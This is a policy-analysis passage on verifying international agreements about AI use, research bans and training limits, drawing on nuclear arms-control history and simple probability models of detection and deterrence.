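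States could avoid some of these problems by listing a site's permitted uses instead of its banned ones. Kimpson suggests that an agreement could require the operator to declare every workload, so that any undeclared workload would count as an anomaly. This would make a data centre dedicated to weather forecasting easy to check, because inspectors could confirm that its chips ran only the forecasting model on weather data, without having to prove that nobody was selecting targets there. But it would not work well for a cloud provider with thousands of customers, and Kimpson didn't test how the overhead of recording every declared workload would grow.

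The layers that depend on people can reveal more directly what the chips were used for. An analyst who sends coordinates to an artillery regiment every morning knows what the coordinates are for. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively ready to use because neither depends on new technology, but say it is unclear how well they would work. They are probably most useful against a violation that needs many participants, and would help much less with a change to one line of software that two engineers know about.

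### Restrictions on research

A ban on certain AI research is much like a ban on certain uses of AI, because in both cases the forbidden work can be small and look much like permitted work. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the new techniques in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Some ideas have to be tested at a larger scale, which would make them easier to detect, but Scher knows of no method that could find every eight-chip cluster in the world.

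The June 2026 study lists 28 mechanisms for checking such a ban. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for organisations that have declared themselves, five for declared chips, and three for stopping dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. Scher notes that five of the 28, such as having leaders announce that they take the ban seriously, aren't verification in the usual sense.

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects, and automatic reviews of code and inference the best ways to monitor declared organisations. These are informal judgments of cost and benefit, and the study didn't test any of the mechanisms. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

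Several of the mechanisms have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so.

Research is easier to inspect than military use in one respect. Scher thinks the people able to advance the most capable AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, so inspectors could know who most of them are and interview them. This advantage will shrink if AI systems take over the research, since anyone can copy software and no copy is likely to defect to the other side. However, Scher expects monitoring AI systems to raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

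The five mechanisms for declared chips overlap most clearly with use commitments. Scher thinks that a rule against all new training could be enforced by classifying what chips do, but that most realistic definitions of forbidden research would be harder to check this way. Experiments on forbidden and permitted training methods may both look like training, and only a review of the code could tell them apart. Such a review is possible because an experiment's design often reveals its purpose, but a strike recommendation doesn't show whether a person will read it.

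### What exists and what would settle the matter

| Part of the scheme | Progress |
|---|---|
| Telling training from inference on a chip | Tested on real chips, mostly one at a time |
| Telling them apart from a whole site's power | Simulated |
| Confirming which model produced an output | Tested on open-weights models with up to about 30 billion weights, with software available to run the check |
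| Confidential computing | Available on some leading chips, but still in need of study against the most sophisticated attacks |
| Network recorders that rivals trust | Proposed |
| A trusted cluster shared by rival states | Proposed |
| Classifiers that look for forbidden content | In use by companies on their own services, without proof that a rival could check |

Nobody has combined these parts into a working inspection, which would be only as reliable as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot programmes and having teams try to defeat the designs.

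A useful pilot could start with a few hundred chips at a willing company. An independent group would give the operator a list of jobs, some of which would break an invented agreement. Inspectors would look for violations using only their instruments and a small trusted cluster. The organisers would publish the shares of forbidden training, undeclared models and forbidden purposes that the inspectors caught, along with the false alarms in each category. A second team would examine all the cluster's output and report what it could learn about the company's secrets.

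The results on training and model identity would mostly show how well methods that work on one machine work across a whole site. The results on what jobs were for would be more informative if the organisers included two kinds of forbidden job. In the first kind, the purpose would appear in the text, and a good test might catch nearly all of them. In the second, the forbidden and permitted jobs would be identical, like the two lorry counts. The inspectors should do no better than chance on the second kind, and if they did, the organisers should look for a leak in the experiment.

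## How likely and how early detection has to be

Inspectors who can't tell whether an artillery unit or a transport ministry is using AI to count lorries may still do enough to hold a state to other promises. They don't have to catch every violation, as long as the state expects to lose by cheating.

### When cheating doesn't pay

Let G be what a state gains by breaking a promise, L what it loses if the other side catches it in time to respond, and p the chance of that. Cheating doesn't pay if

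p × L > G

The loss L includes the punishment and any part of the gain G that the state has to give up. If L is twenty times G, a chance of detection above 5% is enough to deter cheating. If L is only twice G, the chance has to exceed 50%. If L is smaller than G, the state will cheat even if it expects to be caught every time. This simplifies Coe and Vaynman's inequality by leaving out discounting and the possibility that an attempt fails.

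A state's decision to cheat depends on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) assumes that a state with enough money and determination could fool the checks he proposes, but he thinks a state that can't judge its chance of being caught may decide not to risk it. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, given during the debate over the INF Treaty, the deputy director of central intelligence said that the ability to detect and respond to violations deters them.

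The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* disputed this, arguing that the Soviet Union had not been deterred and that its violations often mattered militarily. It cited a new missile, the SS-25, and missile-tracking radar. The best-known radar stood near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American satellites found it in 1983, while it was still being built, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that it broke the treaty on missile defences and agreed to dismantle it. The government had started a building the size of a stadium knowing that satellites would pass overhead, so it probably thought that discovery was likely but would do it little harm. But the radar never went into service, so early detection did deny the Soviet Union the benefit.

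### Repeated violations

A state that breaks a promise many times gives its rival many chances to notice. Suppose the rival has a chance q of detecting each violation. The cheat escapes once with probability 1 − q and escapes n times in a row with probability (1 − q)^n, if the occasions are independent. The chance of at least one detection is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

| Chance of detecting each violation (q) | 1 violation | 30 violations | 300 violations |
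|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 26% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a rival has a 1% chance of detecting each violation, it will very probably catch an army that breaks its promise 300 times, but it will almost certainly miss a single decisive violation. If the forbidden use leaves no trace, repetition doesn't make detection more likely.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose analysts set q at 1% because they think the cheat is equally likely to be using a method that leaves no trace or one that gives a 2% chance of detection per violation. After 300 violations, the chance of detection is about 50%, not the 95% the formula gives. Analysts who put an average q into the formula will be too confident whenever the cheat may have found a method they can't detect.

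The formula also leaves out the gain, which may grow with every violation. If each violation brings an immediate benefit g and the cheat continues until it is caught, it will commit about 1/q violations on average. Cheating is then unprofitable only if the loss from being caught exceeds g/q. At q = 1%, that is a hundred times the benefit of one violation. So an army could know that its rival would eventually catch it and still gain by cheating.

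Deterrence is easier when a violation brings its benefit only at the end. If a training run stops halfway, the developer has only a half-trained model. A propaganda campaign aimed at an election gets its benefit on voting day, so exposing it the week before may prevent most of that benefit. Deterrence is harder for hacking for trade secrets and for unapproved strikes, which bring benefits along the way.

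### Sampled jobs and false alarms

When inspectors rerun a random sample of sealed logs, q, the chance of catching any one forbidden job, is the share of jobs they sample multiplied by the chance that their test recognises a forbidden one. If they sample one job in a thousand and the test recognises 90% of forbidden jobs, q is 0.09%, and the operator would have to run about 3,300 forbidden jobs before the inspectors had a 95% chance of catching at least one.

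Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accepts a 90–95% chance of detecting the diversion of its most sensitive material. To have a 90% chance of catching at least one of ten forbidden AI jobs, inspectors would have to sample about one job in five, even with a perfect test. At a busy site with 10,000 chips, the reruns would occupy roughly 400 to 600 more chips, which is expensive but conceivable. However, even rerunning every job would give inspectors no chance of detecting a forbidden purpose that doesn't appear in the log.

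Catching more violations also means raising more false alarms. Suppose inspectors check ten million jobs, of which 100 are forbidden, with a test that flags 99% of forbidden jobs and wrongly flags one permitted job in a thousand. They get 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine. At an hour each, checking the alarms would take one inspector five years. For at least half the alarms to be genuine, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one permitted job in 100,000.

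The IAEA handles a similar problem by combining cheap methods with expensive ones. Quick, rough measurements of many containers would reveal whether a few were missing a lot of material, and precise measurements of a random sample would reveal whether many were missing a little. Data centre inspectors could copy this, using power sensors to look for one large hidden training run and rerunning jobs to look for many small violations. Baker describes a similar sequence for finding secret facilities, in which cheap methods with many false alarms identify suspected sites and expensive, reliable methods check them. Checking an alarm about an AI job's purpose may mean letting somebody read the job.

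False alarms can weaken deterrence too. If f is the chance that a rival punishes a state that has kept its promise, cheating raises the state's risk of punishment by only p − f, and the condition becomes (p − f) × L > G. A rival that retaliated against every alarm would punish honest states as reliably as cheats, so its threat would give no one a reason to comply. Governments would do better to respond to patterns, such as a site whose failure rate triples in a month.

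### Nitze's standard

The usual definition of how early detection has to be comes from the American negotiator Paul Nitze. During the INF negotiations, he said that if the other side exceeded the treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, the United States should detect it in time to respond effectively and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted in Ford 2009, *FMCT Verification*). Secretary of State James Baker later added that the United States should also be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. Under this standard, small violations are tolerable for a while, provided they don't add up unnoticed.

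Ford, a former US official, points out that the standard for detection is much stricter when a single item matters. If a country has 200 to 300 nuclear weapons, material for another 30 doesn't overturn the balance. In a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, the first secret bomb would be significant immediately. Promises about AI also vary in how much a single violation matters.

Training limits suit Nitze's standard best because, as Daley notes, a large run can produce evidence before the model is finished or deployed. A rival that notices in the second week of a two-month run can demand a halt while the model is still of little use. This advantage disappears if the rival detects the run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, which Daley writes provides "information, not a warning". The advantage is also weaker for small runs, since a 26-minute job would end before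 an inspector could arrive.

Release limits fail the standard of timely detection because one published copy is enough to defeat them, like the first bomb in a disarmed world, and no response can take it back. Perry (1977) observed in *The Faces of Verification* that states do without verification when they trust each other, or when violations would be obvious or unimportant. Violations of a release limit are obvious, so the parties don't need inspectors to find them, but they do need good security around the weights and a penalty that deters developers.

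For most use commitments, evidence of a violation appears only after the act, if at all. That is too late to stop a surprise attack, but hacking or targeting that continues for months is closer to what James Baker called marginal violations. A response after the first fifty violations could still affect the next five hundred.

Some forbidden uses require preparation, however. An army that wanted software to launch its missiles would have to install it, test it and train crews, and the system might then stand ready for years. In any month, a defector might talk or a spy might find a manual. If the rival had a 1% chance of discovering the system each month, it would have a 45% chance of discovering it within five years.

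The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. It could send launch orders to the missile force after an attack had cut off the leadership, with a small crew in a bunker making the final decision. The Western public learned about it only in 1993, and eight years is a long time to wait for evidence. This is a single case, though, and American intelligence may have known sooner.

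### Three inspections or seven

Nitze did not say how likely detection had to be. Governments had already disagreed about this in the test ban talks that Daley describes, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.

By then the American figure had come down a lot. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, it was 20 in August 1960, when Moscow first proposed three. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean explained to a Soviet deputy foreign minister that the United States wanted one inspection for every five tremors that instruments could not identify. He recalled the conversation in a letter to his superiors (Dean, 1963, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). Soviet scientists counted no more than 60 such tremors a year in their country, which meant at most twelve inspections. American scientists counted more, which could mean up to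 twenty. Better instruments allowed Dean to go down to between eight and ten.

Dean thought a quota of two or three inspections would amount to one, because Washington would argue endlessly after the first about whether to use another and would never dare to use the last.

To see what was at stake, suppose that five of the 60 suspicious events in a year are secret tests, that inspectors choose sites at random, and that they recognise any test site they visit.

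| Inspections a year | Chance of catching one particular test | Chance of catching at least one of the five | Loss needed to deter all five, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 7 | 12% | 47% | 2.1 |
| 12 | 20% | 69% | 1.5 |

Picking the most suspicious tremors would have improved real inspectors' chances of detecting a test, but they might have missed evidence buried underground. Seven inspections are about twice as good as three, but whether three would have been enough depends on whether Moscow stood to lose four times as much from being caught as it gained from cheating, which seismologists couldn't determine.

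American officials didn't agree among themselves either. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) records a White House meeting at which Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said six inspections, or eight to ten, gave a high enough probability to rule out a significant test. John McCone, the CIA director, wrote a rebuttal. He believed the Soviet Union could spread a series of useful tests over several locations without danger of detection.

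The negotiators hadn't agreed on what counted as an inspection. At the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, an American delegate quoted Secretary of State Dean Rusk's question about the figures, "the number of what?" Seven brief visits to a site the host had chosen would be worth less than three visits by a team free to search and drill.

A misunderstanding made the dispute over the number of inspections worse. Soviet officials came away from the talks with Dean believing that he had offered two to four. He denied it, and his aide confirmed his account, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Wittner writes in *Looking Back* that Khrushchev had already persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept two or three, and felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report from April 1963, described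 a Western compromise believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer, and the treaty did not ban underground tests.

Daley also describes how opponents of a nuclear test ban used technical doubt. Exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity muffles the tremor, so a cheat could in principle hide a test. Opponents assumed that this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. According to the preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification, disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable.

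Later experience with nuclear verification was more encouraging. Mauricio Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of each kind of verification system, though weaker predecessors did fail. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, and governments then strengthened the rules. No state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared site under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards; violators used secret sites instead. This suggests that AI verification should be judged by its chance of detecting a cheat's best method, which will usually involve undeclared hardware.

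The IAEA also had to decide how much material counts as significant. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a weapon, though critics say a bomb could need far less. The parties to the Shenzhen understanding haven't begun to write definitions like this. Ifft's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (2014) counts 90 definitions in the New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons and 124 in its predecessor. People who know how to write them may become scarcer. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) notes that the last treaty between the two largest nuclear powers has expired without a replacement, and warns that future negotiators may be less capable as a result.

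### After a breach

Ifft, who wrote about these treaties for a German-American-Russian group, calls the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect" of verification regimes. One example is the INF Treaty, whose inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided. Americans became aware of a Russian problem after 2010, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). The State Department reported every year from 2014 to 2017 that Russia was in violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017).

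The United States considered building new missiles and suspending or leaving arms control agreements. The Congressional Research Service notes that analysts objected that leaving would remove all constraints on Russia's nuclear forces. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019, five years after it first publicly accused Russia of violating it. By then, American officials said that Russia had deployed the missile. Detection had partly worked, but the response had not stopped Russia from benefiting from the violation.

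A state that discovers a forbidden training run has the widest choice of responses. It can ask for an explanation, demand an inspection, stop selling chips or begin a run of its own. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection followed by the suspension of market access. Governments would then not have to invent a response while the model is training.

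After a forbidden release, a government can mostly just defend itself. It can repair the software flaws that the model might find, ask websites to remove copies, which slows the spread a little, and punish the developer or the state behind it. Responding with a dangerous release of its own would make everyone less safe.

Responding in kind is the obvious answer to a forbidden military use, but the threat to do so may work less well against automated command than it did against gas. A commander who answered gas with gas hurt the enemy. A government that answered automated command by automating its own would also accept a greater risk of starting a war by accident, so a rival may doubt that it would. Sanctions, indictments and publicity avoid this problem, but they need evidence that other countries will believe. They also do little during a war, when the two sides have already imposed most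 of the penalties they can.

### Estimates that would settle the dispute

The three views of use commitments rest on different expectations about q and G. People who consider these promises weak by nature expect q to stay near zero under any inspection that an army would accept. People who consider them only harder to check expect equipment to raise q far enough. People who expect them to hold with little checking think G is small enough that even a low q will do. Someone could try to measure q and G for a given use.

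An army could run the same exercise with and without officers approving ordinary strikes and compare the results. If approval adds a minute per target and the army still hits nearly everything, G is small. If air defence crews miss half the incoming missiles while they wait for approval, no realistic penalty will make the army keep the promise in wartime, and the negotiators should exempt air defence. To estimate q, the two sides could have a team hide violations in an exercise while inspectors look for them. Mittelsteadt suggests inspecting only the part of a weapon that controls firing, to see whether its instructions could come from software. If that caught 1% of unapproved strikes and the army made a hundred a day, the rival would probably know within days. The promise would hold if the army expected to lose more from being caught than it gained from a hundred unapproved strikes.

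For automated nuclear launch, n is one if the evidence appears only at the launch, and q hardly matters, because the retaliation would be the same whether a person or a machine gave the order. The useful estimates concern the years before a launch, when the system exists but hasn't fired. They are the chance per month that a spy, an inspector or a defector finds the system, and how much a government believes it would gain by having it. If leaders think automation protects them against a strike on their capital, G is large. If they fear a false alarm more, G may be negative, and they would keep the promise even without inspectors.

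A promise not to attack the other side's power grid depends mostly on L, since the victim will notice the blackout. The dispute is then about how sure the victim must be of who attacked before it retaliates, and how severely it would retaliate.

Governments could agree on how to measure q before they agree on anything else. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the 1996 comprehensive test ban. He thinks that would take too long for AI and proposes short, repeated trials, which might begin as separate national exercises. Such trials would provide little information about G and L, which depend on how much each government values a military advantage and fears the other's anger.
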